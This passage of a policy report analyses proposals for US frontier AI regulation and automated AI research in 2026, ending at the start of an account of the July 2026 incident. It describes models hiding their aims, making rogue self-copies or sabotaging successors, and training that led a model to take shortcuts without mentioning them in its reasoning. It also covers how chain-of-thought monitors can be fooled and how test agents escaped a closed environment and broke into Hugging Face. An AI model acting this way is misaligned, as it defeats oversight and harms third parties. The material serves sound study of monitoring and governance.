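3. automated AI research and development;
4. harmful manipulation, including large influence operations;
5. autonomy, which includes misalignment and loss of control.

For each domain, the developer must explain how it tests for the risk and why those tests are good enough. It must also say which test results or model behaviour would make it respond, and when it would notify federal authorities. One named officer is responsible for the framework, and the regulator publishes all the frameworks in a catalogue. The regulator can add domains but cannot remove any of these five, because Congress would write them into the statute.

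### Standards that can only rise

The state laws leave the quality of a framework largely to the company that writes it. Under the blueprint, the regulator would set minimum standards for every framework and update them periodically. Developers could advise on the standards, but the regulator would make the final decision. It would draw on the companies' own commitments, CAISI's technical work, independent research and examiners' findings.

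Each update must protect the public at least as well as the one before. Better safety methods may justify dropping an old technique, provided the margin of safety does not shrink. For example, the regulator could stop requiring a person to approve every command an AI agent runs if an automatic monitor caught more attacks, but it could not drop the requirement just because companies found it expensive.

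ARI presents a federal floor as a way to stop companies from revising their own commitments, but it would work only for commitments the regulator had already adopted. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. A federal floor would have prevented that change only if the standards in force had included a similar requirement.

The rule also makes mistakes harder to correct. A regulator that wanted to drop a useless requirement would have to show that safety would not suffer, which is difficult without an agreed measure of safety. The regulator may also require every company to adopt a stronger safeguard once one company demonstrates it. A rich developer might therefore promote expensive safeguards to burden its rivals, while a poorer one might keep quiet about a good idea. Congress should expect these problems, though they are reasonable to accept if companies would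 otherwise keep weakening their promises.

### Compliance, adequacy and private verifiers

ARI separates compliance from adequacy, as GovAI's researchers do, but judges adequacy by whether a framework meets the federal minimum. If a framework promises a cyber test every three months, a compliance examiner checks that the tests took place, while an adequacy examiner considers whether every three months is often enough. The auditors in the September accord have a task closer to compliance, because they are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended.

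At first, the government would both check compliance and judge adequacy. Private organisations could eventually do the compliance work, but the government would always judge adequacy. Federal teams would test the models, and a standing team modelled on the Federal Reserve's bank supervisors, much like the one Wills proposes, would examine each company's practices. Tests can show that a company did nothing after its model crossed a threshold, and examiners can find out if the company never ran the test. Incident reports and legally protected whistleblowers could also prompt an examination outside the normal schedule.

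The handover to private verifiers would have three phases:

1. The government conducts every examination.
2. In each risk domain, the government and one accredited verifier, chosen by the developer, both examine the developer.
3. Two accredited verifiers examine the developer in each domain. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

A domain moves to the next phase only when a designated official, such as the Secretary of Commerce, certifies that enough accredited verifiers exist. Even in the last phase, government examiners keep a share of the work in every domain so they don't lose their skills.

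ARI would use private verifiers because of the volume of work. With two examinations for each combination of developer and domain, five developers and five domains would require 50 examinations per round, and ten developers and seven domains would require 140. ARI thinks the government can keep enough expertise to judge the work but probably not enough staff to do all of it. If no good private market develops, the government stays in the first phase, which is a sensible fallback but leaves the staffing problem unsolved.

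### Reports on automated research

ARI proposes a separate reporting system for automated AI research, because such research could speed up progress in every other domain while leaving people less able to follow the work. ARI models the system on the reports that listed companies file with the US securities regulator. Developers would report every quarter, and also within four business days of discovering a material change in how far they had automated their research.

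The reports rely on figures that an outsider can audit, such as the share of compute that AI systems use for autonomous work. Developers' own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' time the AI replaced, only supplement these figures. Each report must also describe human review. If AI agents made 10,000 changes to a company's code in a quarter and people examined 400 of them, the company would report a review rate of 4%. It would also have to show whether people could intervene before the company used the results, and whether the work arrived slowly enough for them to assess it.

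The filings would be confidential, with public summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight, and the government would publish an annual report combining the companies' figures. Companies would face penalties for knowingly false statements, but never for a truthful disclosure alone. This removes one reason to hide bad news, but companies would still have another, because a disclosure could lead to tighter reporting duties and stricter standards later.

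The four-day deadline runs from when the company discovers a change. A company that measures automation only at the end of each quarter could take almost three months to discover one, so the rules would also need to specify how often companies must measure it.

### The power to stop a developer

If an unforeseen danger emerges that the standards do not cover, senior officials in offices named by the statute could issue an emergency order to halt development, internal use or release. They could also require a particular safeguard or recall a model already in service.

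The order takes effect immediately and lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. If it does, the order stays in force while the court hears the case on an expedited schedule, but lapses if the court does not rule within a fixed period, whose length ARI does not specify. The court can uphold the order only if there is substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and the developer can appeal.

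ARI expects officials to need this power rarely, because every framework must already contain conditions for stopping. In the one example it gives, a dispute over whether a mitigation (a safeguard against a particular risk) is adequate halts further development or deployment until the dispute is resolved.

That rule takes up a single sentence but could matter more than the emergency power. In an emergency, the government must quickly prove its case to a judge. A dispute over a mitigation effectively pauses the model, because the developer has to wait, with no time limit, before anyone has shown that harm is close. ARI does not specify who may raise a dispute or how strong the grounds must be. If one examiner's doubts were enough, the regulator could stop a company for months, whereas if the rule required a formal finding, the company could carry on while officials prepared it. Congress would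 have to settle this, and its choice would largely determine how strict the whole system is.

### A cyber threshold crossed during internal use

The law would cover Larch, a hypothetical company, because it trained its newest model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and spent $600 million on training last year. Larch's framework includes a test in which the model tries to break into ten simulated company networks. If the model breaks into five or more without human help, Larch must disconnect it from the internet and notify the regulator within a day.

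On Monday the model breaks into seven. Larch has not released the model, but its engineers have used it for three weeks to write code and run experiments. Since internal use counts as deployment, Larch disconnects the model and notifies the regulator that evening. While checking its records, Larch also finds that the model has been running far more experiments without human review than the last quarterly report described. That is a material change, so Larch must file by Friday.

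Federal testers repeat the test on Tuesday, and the model breaks into eight networks. Larch installs a monitor to block attacks and asks to reconnect the model, because its research has almost stopped.

On Wednesday the testers stage 20 attacks and the monitor misses three. The examiners call the monitor inadequate. Larch replies that a real attack takes many steps and that the monitor would catch at least one of them. Because they now disagree about whether a mitigation is adequate, Larch must stop work on the model. If Larch stops, the examiners and the company can settle the question between themselves, and no official needs emergency powers.

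Larch refuses, and reconnects the model on Thursday morning. The examiners alert the designated official, who issues an emergency order at noon. Larch must obey at once, and the order will lapse at noon on Sunday. On Friday Larch submits its filing on automated research. The government also goes to court that day, and the court keeps the order in force over the weekend.

The judge hears the case the following week. The tests are good evidence that the model could do severe harm, but weaker evidence that harm is imminent, because the model has attacked nobody and real networks may be harder to break into than simulated ones. Larch might well win, which would end the order. But the dispute over the monitor would continue, so Larch would still have to stop work under its own framework and could face a penalty for having refused.

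Two weeks later an improved monitor blocks all 20 staged attacks. A careful examiner would ask for a longer test, because a monitor that misses 14% of attacks would still have about a 5% chance of blocking all 20. After a longer test, the examiners accept the monitor and work resumes. In its next update, the regulator can require every developer to run a test at least that long.

The system responds within hours of a test result. But the model was connected to the internet and untested for the three weeks before Monday, and it may have had this ability the whole time. ARI wants tests at critical times in a model's development and use, so the standards should require a test before internal use begins.

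### State laws and the fight over preemption

Preemption means federal law overrides state law. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 and dropped it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a light national law that would override state AI laws. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* praises the March plan for its premise that innovation should generally need no permission. ARI took the other side, signing a letter to Congress which argued that federal law should be "a floor, not a ceiling" and which the Economic Policy Institute published as *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026).

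OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes combining safety rules with preemption. Under this approach, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", Congress would build a national law on the rules that California, New York and Illinois have developed, and override state laws that regulate "the same frontier safety risks". States could still legislate on other subjects, such as protecting children.

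ARI would leave state laws in place. Complying with a federal rule would satisfy a state rule only if the federal one covers the same conduct and protects people at least as well. If a federal law gave developers five days to report an incident, they would still have to meet New York's 72-hour deadline. If it gave them 48 hours, the federal report would also satisfy New York's rule. OpenAI's plan would remove New York's deadline in either case.

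| | OpenAI, June 2026 | ARI, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether a model is safe enough to release | The developer, after CAISI's recommendations | The developer, within federal minimum standards |
| If officials run out of time to test | The developer may release the model | No automatic right to release |
| Models in internal use | Periodic assessments by certified outside organisations | The same standards and examinations as for released models |
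| Power to stop a model | CAISI has none | Emergency order with court review, and stopping conditions in each framework |
| State laws on the same risks | Congress overrides them | They remain, and federal compliance counts where it is at least as protective |
| Protection from lawsuits | No "blanket safe harbors" | No immunity, safe harbour or presumption against liability |

Khan (2026), in an Institute for Security and Technology commentary also called *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, identifies a serious timing problem in OpenAI's plan. Congress can override state laws in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop the tests and standards meant to replace them, and developers might face no working rules in the meantime. ARI's plan avoids this gap because a state law loses force only where an equivalent federal duty already exists.

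Khan also warns that courts could spend years deciding what "the same frontier safety risks" means. ARI's plan has a similar weakness, because someone must decide whether a federal rule is "at least as protective" as a state one, and the answer will be unclear when one is stricter in some ways and looser in others. In the meantime, developers would probably comply with both, which is expensive but much safer for the public than complying with neither.

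ARI's position on state AI laws has shifted a little. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* set six minimum conditions for any federal law, among them mandatory standards, tests before release and independent checks. Congress could override state rules on frontier AI only if the federal law met all six, and then only within a narrow area. ARI suggested this area might include national security matters such as cyber and weapons risks. The blueprint, published days later, has no such exception and leaves states free to go beyond the federal minimum.

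The federal law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Before then, the GAO would review how well each part had worked. Expiry would force Congress to reconsider rules written for a technology that may have changed completely. But a company that disliked the law could get rid of it by persuading Congress to do nothing.

### What the text assumes

ARI states outright the premise that its cycles of standards and examinations "work only if frontier capabilities advance at a pace the cycles can match". It says automated research could break this condition "in the long run". That phrase, the gradual handover to verifiers and the nine-year term suggest that ARI expects the cycles to keep up for some time, though this is an inference. ARI takes no position on whether automation will lead to runaway acceleration or stall, and wants the filings to provide evidence.

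The filings are therefore only a partial hedge against fast progress. Officials would learn from them that the standards had fallen behind, but the filings would not speed up the writing of new ones. In the meantime, officials would have to rely on emergency orders and the stopping conditions in the frameworks.

ARI wants standards "rooted in model capabilities and operational conduct, not hypothetical or supposed capabilities", and it chose its five domains with developers' current tests in mind. This protects companies from rules based on speculation, but it also assumes that a dangerous ability will show up in a test, or in a model's conduct, before it does serious damage. Khan notes that loss of control and recursive self-improvement, which fall within two of the five domains, have no accepted measurements.

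The emergency power has the same weakness, since a court needs substantial evidence of severe harm. It would work better against a model that can demonstrably break into networks than against one whose developers only suspect it is hiding its aims. The rule on disputed mitigations protects better in the second case because doubt about a safeguard is enough to stop work.

That rule also means the blueprint does not depend on alignment being easy. If nobody can show that a safeguard against loss of control is adequate, the developer has to wait, for years if necessary. Officials might not be willing to keep a very valuable company waiting that long, but they would have the authority to do so under the blueprint.

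### ARI's requests outside the blueprint

Many of ARI's other domestic requests have little to do with catastrophe. It wants chatbots that impersonate people to disclose that they are AI, limits on deceptive AI material in federal elections, better data on AI's effect on jobs, and a simple way for artists and writers to keep their work out of training data. It also wants more public money for academic AI research, and faster permits for data centres and the power plants that supply them. The request for faster permits suggests that ARI does not want to slow AI as such.

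ARI has become stricter about incident reporting. Its list of priorities proposes a voluntary database, but the blueprint would require developers to report safety incidents promptly. Carson (2026, *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow*) argues that the duty should extend to incidents during internal training and testing, and that companies should have to preserve the records.

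ARI also wants clear liability for AI agents. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a 2025 report on ARI's research page, compares ordinary lawsuits, immunity for companies that take safety measures in advance, and compensation funds that pay victims without requiring proof of fault. The blueprint rules out giving frontier developers immunity in exchange for compliance. If Larch's model damaged a hospital's network, the hospital could sue even if Larch had passed every examination.

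### Objections from both sides

Opponents of heavy regulation fear that plans like this would slow American companies. Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, published in November 2026, warns that "expansive regulations", pauses and limits on data centres could constrain those companies and reduce AI's economic benefits. It prefers more safety research and support for CAISI, now called CAISSI. ARI answers that its rules apply only to a few rich developers, accept federal compliance in place of equivalent state duties, and expire. This is convincing for small companies, which would have no duties under the rules, but less so for the developers they cover, who could lose months to a dispute over one safeguard and would get no protection from lawsuits in return.

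Critics on the other side worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Khan notes that a regulator that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from the party with the most technical skill, which in AI is usually the developer. ARI addresses this problem in detail. Developers would pay verifiers through a fund that the regulator runs. Verifiers and government examiners would rotate, and both would face limits on taking jobs at the companies they had examined. A marked difference between two examinations of the same developer would prompt a review.

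ARI would also cap the share of a verifier's income that comes from any one developer, but the cap can't be very low in a small market. If a verifier works only for five developers, at least one of them must supply 20% or more of its income. Rotation has a drawback too, because examiners who leave take what they have learnt about a company with them. The second verifier is probably the strongest protection, because the government would assign it and the developer couldn't choose a lenient one. But it would be added only in the last phase, and until then the blueprint relies on the independence and skill of government staff.

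Others will say the plan is too slow. Congress has to pass it, the agency has to hire people whom AI companies also want, and developers have to file their frameworks before the regulator begins its regular updates. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) sees an appetite for heavy regulation in the new Congress but expects that the administration, which prefers light regulation, could veto any bill. ARI's emergency power and four-day filings would help only after the plan became law.

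Congress could reduce the delay by first passing the parts that need the fewest staff. Incident reporting, filings on automated research and the emergency power could take effect within months, using CAISI's existing testers, while the new agency worked on its standards. The blueprint doesn't rule this out, though ARI calls the blueprint's three functions "inseparable".

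## IAPS's proposals for AI research done by AI

ARI's cycle of standards and examinations works only while officials can keep up with AI, and IAPS has planned for the case in which they can't. It treats "fully automated AI R&D, or recursive self-improvement" as a risk to manage now, and its memo *Scaling Securely* is about sudden jumps in capability. But most of IAPS's proposals are incremental, including reports, access for outsiders and more experts in government.

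### How the feedback loop works

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems take over some of the work of AI research, and the larger effective workforce builds better AI systems, which can take over more of the work. Chan is at GovAI, and the co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper concentrates on software because a company can put a better model to work almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

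Frontier AI companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that one company's present compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers if models reached expert level and cost about as much to run as they do now.

But discoveries tend to get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Chan and colleagues describe the balance with a number, *r*, the returns to research effort. Roughly, *r* is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort to date doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and *r* is 1.5. Doubling the total effort makes the software 2<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 2.8, times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2.8 times as many artificial researchers. The next doubling of effort needs twice as much work, but the larger workforce finishes it in about 70% of the time (2 ÷ 2.8), and the one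 after that is quicker still. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and progress slows.

Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's estimates of *r*, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed at that level and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be improving ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half of full automation.

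The amount of work that a company's staff can review doesn't grow as the company adds AI systems. If the staff can check 500 experiments a week, they can check half of them when the AI systems run 1,000, but only 5% when the systems run 10,000. Chan and colleagues add that people who do less of the research may lose the expertise they need to notice a problem.

### What could slow it down

Experiments need compute, and a million artificial researchers would have to share the same chips. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers can already learn some things from very small experiments. How much they can learn this way is probably the most important open question about the loop, and the companies hold most of the data that could be used to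 answer it.

Some experiments are also slow. A large training run can take three months or more, no matter how capable the AI that designed it. Companies can partly avoid the wait by training an existing model further. Tasks that AI can't do would also limit the speedup. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, even infinitely fast AI could make research at most ten times faster.

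Research judgement may be one of those tasks. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better proposal in 92 pairs of ideas for safety research. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. With only 92 pairs, 60% is hard to tell from guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. But Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. The two findings are compatible if models judge best where a later experiment gives a clear score, as it often does in capabilities research.

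### The evidence in late 2026

The automation of AI research is well documented. Chan and colleagues write that Anthropic reported that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The company also estimated that AI did 26% of its research and development work in August with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. According to GovAI's summary of their paper, OpenAI's systems were by September routinely completing research tasks that would take its staff days.

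These figures are hard to interpret. Anthropic based the 26% on ratings by its own models, and that share of the work may not account for the same share of the value. A company whose AI writes four fifths of its code doesn't do research five times as fast, because research involves more than writing code. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable, but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

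A common measure of AI progress is the length of task a system can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and said the trend might have quickened in 2024. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. The length would have to double about every five months to grow from two working days in September 2026 to two working months by mid-2028. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach two working months in the spring of 2029. These extrapolations therefore assume somewhat faster progress than the long-run trend.

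It is less clear that automation is speeding up AI progress in general. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best scores on its combined index of capabilities had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. That speed-up began well before AI led a noticeable share of Anthropic's research, so the feedback loop is unlikely to have caused it. Chan and colleagues call the progress of the last few years "largely steady". They think productivity gains from automation are still below the level that would set off an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

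Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from the companies, and the new transparency laws don't focus on research automation. An official should take the 26% seriously as a sign of where research is going, but it doesn't show that progress has begun to speed itself up.

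### Reports on models in internal use

IAPS's earliest detailed work on this problem is about models that a company uses before anyone outside sees them. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (2025), Acharya and Delaney warn that another state could steal such a model, or that the model could make rogue copies of itself on company servers or corrupt the development of its successor. They ask companies to learn from the security of nuclear and biological research. They also ask the US government to evaluate more internal systems and to give companies intelligence about threats. Their published summary sets no deadline for these measures and no penalty for companies that decline.

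IAPS's next proposal, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, April 2026), is much more exact. It sets out a reporting standard that would fit California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice. A developer first asks whether an internal system poses a higher risk than anything it has released, perhaps because the system is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes its aims harder to check. If so, the developer needs a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that using the system is acceptably safe.

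The argument covers three factors:

- **Means:** whether the model could do serious harm without anyone noticing.
- **Motive:** whether it is inclined to. One test gives the model what looks like an unwatched chance to act against the developer.
- **Opportunity:** whether its permissions and the company's monitoring would let it.

The developer applies the same three factors to employees who might misuse the model, and reports on them in a confidential annex. It must also present the strongest arguments against its own conclusion.

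If a new system or a serious incident invalidates the old safety case, the developer should send the regulator an update within 14 days. Otherwise it should report every three months, in case many small changes have added up to a large one. Anthropic began using an early version of its Mythos Preview model internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. If the standard had applied then, regulators would have had a full report by 10 March, four weeks before the announcement. But Anthropic could still have started using the model before finishing the report or receiving a reply.

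Delaney and colleagues also want figures on automation. A company could report how much compute it uses for experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people, or how much it spends on running AI researchers compared with the salaries of human ones. These figures resemble those in ARI's filings on automated research. The IAPS standard also accepts staff surveys on how much AI speeds up the work, provided the company takes care over the wording and who answers.

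Current law does little to require any of this. SB 53 and the RAISE Act make large developers publish a plan for managing the risks of internal use, follow it, and report every three months or on "another reasonable schedule". Delaney and colleagues note that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. A thin plan would therefore be enough to comply. The IAPS standard, including the 14 days, binds a company only if a regulator adopts it or the company writes it into its own plan. The EU's code requires more detail, but it binds only the companies that signed it, and it is unclear how far the underlying AI Act covers purely internal use.

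The standard's baseline is also a problem, because a safety case need only show that internal use adds no meaningful risk compared with AI systems and other tools that are already public. GovAI's researchers have warned that this kind of reasoning can lower standards across the industry step by step. If a company releases an internal model that is only slightly riskier than the last public one, it can make the same argument for its next model against a riskier baseline. Fast progress would make these steps more frequent.

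Of the three arguments, Delaney and colleagues expect the one about motive to matter most in the long run. They say that claims that a model lacks the means for harm will fail as models improve, and that controls on opportunity would be a "fragile defense" against a powerful model with bad aims. But arguments about motive are also the hardest to support, because models sometimes pretend to have the aims their developers want. The reports would therefore be most useful before models become very powerful.

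### Whether people can still read a model's reasoning

One way to learn about a model's aims is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose that developers report regularly on whether this still works. They list five conditions, each of which depends on the ones before it:

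1. The model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so for hard problems. Developers would let qualified outsiders read the raw text and check relevant details of the model's design.
2. People can read the text. Developers would report a legibility score from 0 to 4.
3. The text reflects how the model really reached its answer.
4. A monitor that reads the text catches harmful behaviour. Developers would report the share that gets past it.
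5. The monitor does better with the text than it would by watching the model's actions alone.

The third condition is the hardest to test because it can fail in several ways. A model may produce an answer first and the reasons afterwards. Testers can look for this by slipping a hint into a question and checking whether the model's written reasoning mentions using it. A model's exact wording might also carry hidden information, so testers reword the reasoning and check whether the model then performs worse. Sometimes the model needs the extra computation that writing allows, but the words don't match that computation. No single test finds all of these failures, so Davies and Bearman ask for a set of tests.

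There is good reason to ask now, because some recent models are harder to monitor. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and said the model could do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than past models, though still legible. Anthropic's own tests, however, found less unfaithful reasoning in its more powerful models.

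Training can also accidentally make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts it discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved. Delaney and colleagues mention at least two cases in which Anthropic accidentally trained models in a similar way.

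Developers would report the five indicators every quarter or with each new model. Davies and Bearman found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already disclosed the fifth indicator fully and the other four partly. They conclude that reporting all five is feasible. Companies could probably report the scores, but it is less certain that they would give outsiders the access needed to check them, since they worry that rivals could train their own models on the raw reasoning.

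A company that refuses would suffer only damage to its reputation. Davies and Bearman admit that this may not be enough, because OpenAI disclosed the decline in GPT-6 Astra, drew heavy criticism and released the model anyway. They cite a stronger proposal from Shah and Dragan, under which a developer that moved away from written reasoning would have to show that people could still monitor its model. Unlike disclosure alone, this would shift the burden of proof from everyone else to the company.

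### Evaluators inside the companies

Because developers write most of these reports about themselves, IAPS also wants independent experts to work inside the companies. Its *Embedded Evaluators for Frontier AI* focuses on the contracts between evaluators and companies, and argues that the evaluators' work will be credible only if those contracts rest on five foundations. A contract is a sensible place to start because it needs no new law, and it can settle what evaluators may see and publish before they have any findings that could embarrass the company.

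*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a separate proposal, illustrates what such evaluators could do. They would continuously examine how a company monitors its AI agents, what the agents have permission to do, and how well the models are aligned. They would have the same access as company staff who do similar assessments. The proposal asks developers to begin these assessments now.

Continuous access suits a fast scenario better than periodic reports do. An evaluator who sits in on the company's work could find out within days that agents had begun running experiments without review, instead of at the end of the quarter. Several companies have already allowed some of this access, sharing internal models and their raw reasoning with METR in a pilot in early 2026. Anthropic has said it would "generally seek" to tell evaluators about a model's design if the design is highly relevant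 to the risk, but it has also warned about leaks.

The weakness of this arrangement is that it depends on the company's consent. If a company refuses to sign, the evaluators can only say so publicly. If it signs and then withholds something, they can use whatever remedies the contract gives them, but they can't order the company to stop. Government supervisors like those Wills proposes would have a legal right to the same information and the power to act on it.

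### Preparing the government

In *Scaling Securely*, IAPS asks the executive branch to strengthen the government's oversight and capacity within six months while keeping the country's technological lead. The short period suggests that IAPS expects AI to progress quickly. *Priorities for Frontier AI Policy* is broader and calls for rules across the whole life of a model. Both papers are advice, which officials can ignore without penalty, though they would still face the risk.

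*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), proposes a budget for part of the same task. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly. CAISI would also write guidelines for managing rapid improvement in AI.

Hiring staff takes time even when there is money for it. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, considers seven crises that AI could cause within two to five years, such as attacks on critical infrastructure or the design of biological agents. It finds that the government has some capable teams but that most of the relevant experts work elsewhere. The full report, which the Institute for Law & AI published in 2025, says that even expedited hiring routinely takes three to six months. One scheme for borrowing staff excludes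 for-profit companies, where much of the expertise is.

O'Brien and colleagues want agencies to list the experts they already have. They also propose a National AI Reserve Corps, a pool of outside experts with security clearances already in place who could start work when a crisis began. "Zero-hour" contracts, agreed in advance, would let firms do the same. The other recommendations would widen hiring powers, speed up clearances and train federal recruiters. The published summary gives no dates and no consequences for agencies that fail to act.

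The reserve of experts with security clearances depends least on a forecast of all IAPS's proposals. It would be useful in a slow crisis as well as a fast one, and it would cost little until it was used. But it has to exist before the crisis. Many of its members would presumably come from the companies whose models had caused the crisis, so the government would also need conflict-of-interest rules that it could apply within hours.

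### Rule cycles and doubling times

How quickly a rule goes out of date depends on the time between updates and on the speed of AI progress. If capability doubles at a steady rate, it grows between updates by a factor of

growth = 2<sup>(time between updates ÷ doubling time)</sup>.

The table applies this to the 14-day updates and quarterly reports in the IAPS standard, the upper end of the hiring times above, and federal standards revised every two years. The two-year cycle is an assumption, because ARI's blueprint says only that the regulator would update its standards periodically.

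| Time between updates | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.05-fold | 1.08-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 3 months | 1.35-fold | 1.7-fold | 8-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold | 64-fold |
| 2 years | 11-fold | 64-fold | 17 million-fold |

Suppose capability is measured by the length of task a model can complete, and officials write a standard for models that can do one day's work. By the time they revise it, the standard will apply to models that can do about two weeks' work if that length doubles every seven months, or about three months' work if it doubles every four. Quarterly reports are much less outdated at either speed, because the model described in the last report is still fairly similar to the one in use.

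If the length of time a model can work alone doubled every month, quarterly reports would also be too slow. A regulator would read about a model that can work alone for a day when the company already had one that could work for eight. Two years of such growth would multiply that time by about 17 million. Limits on compute and experiments would probably stop the growth long before then, but a two-year cycle would be useless at that speed. Only the 14-day updates would still describe roughly the right system, but officials who needed six months to hire anyone could do little with them.

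The calculation doesn't account for how many copies of a model a company runs or how fast they work. A model that can do tasks twice as long isn't twice as dangerous, and danger may rise suddenly when a model gains one particular skill, perhaps the day after a report. METR's measure also uses tasks with clear goals and counts a model as able to do a task if it succeeds about half the time, so it probably overstates how well the model would handle a messy research project.

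Assuming a steady rate is the most important simplification, because the loop that worries IAPS would shorten the doubling time. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 20% less time than the one before, the 64-fold increase would take just under 15 months instead of 24. Something would eventually have to slow this acceleration, because otherwise growth would become infinite after 20 months. A regulator could tie deadlines to changes in capability instead of the calendar, as the 14-day rule does. But that rule, like ARI's four-day filings, works only if the company tests often enough to notice the change.

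### Directing automated research toward safety

*Differential Automation* is IAPS's most direct response to the loop. IAPS would steer automated research as well as monitor it, so that "an effective share" of the work that frontier models do goes to efforts critical to security. If AI speeds up the development of dangerous capabilities, it should speed up safeguards too. Somebody would have to decide what share is effective, and IAPS's summary doesn't specify who would enforce that share or what would happen to a company that fell short.

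There is evidence that automated safety research can work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. *ReSI* (2026) describes a loop in which AI repeatedly improves a model's safety and every update has to pass a fixed check. Such a check, known as a Pareto gate, normally passes an update only if it improves one measure without making another worse.

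Both approaches rely on people already knowing how to measure the failure. The agents could try many methods because they could test which ones worked. There may be no such test for a model that hides its aims, or the model may recognise the test. People would then have to judge whether a research result was sound, and they couldn't safely leave this to AI, because models did poorly on *TASTE*. Chan and colleagues call the reliable use of AI for oversight an unsolved challenge.

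Suppose a company does 100 units of research a week, 10 of them on safety, and its experts can check 50, enough to cover all the safety research. Automation then raises the total to 1,000 units, and the company triples safety's share to 30%. It now does 300 units of safety research, but its experts can still check only 50, or one in six. Its other research has meanwhile grown from 90 units to 700, so the company understands less of what it is doing even though a larger share of its research is on safety.

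The unchecked work could also be harmful. If the models doing the research have bad aims, a safety programme gives them access to the tools meant to control them. Acharya and Delaney's "successor sabotage" would be easiest in research that nobody can verify. Incompetence may be a more likely danger. A company could rely on many plausible papers that share the same mistake.

IAPS's approach is more promising for ordinary security work, such as repairing software or strengthening the defences around a model's weights. After an AI system does this work, other systems can attack the result, and people can see whether they got in. A successful attack is clear evidence of a fault, although a failed one proves less. A sensible version of the policy would start with this kind of work. It would also assign some automated researchers to develop better tests, because each reliable new test lets people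 delegate more of the remaining research to AI.

A company that had to spend 30% of its research compute on safety would have a reason to cheat by relabeling work it already does, because much research improves both safety and the product. Making a model follow instructions better, for example, does both. Auditors could catch the crudest cases by asking for the results and trying to reproduce them, but that would take up the time of the same scarce experts. If checking remains the bottleneck, a larger share for safety won't be enough, and the company would have to slow its other research, which employees of AI companies discussed in a July 2026 letter on pacing.

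## The July 2026 OpenAI incident and the responses to it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. The incident involved an internal model, and IAPS had published its standard for reporting on such models three months earlier to help prevent this kind of harm.

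### What happened

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release, and some to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. It had also cut the agents off from the internet and from one another, but they got around both restrictions.

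Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
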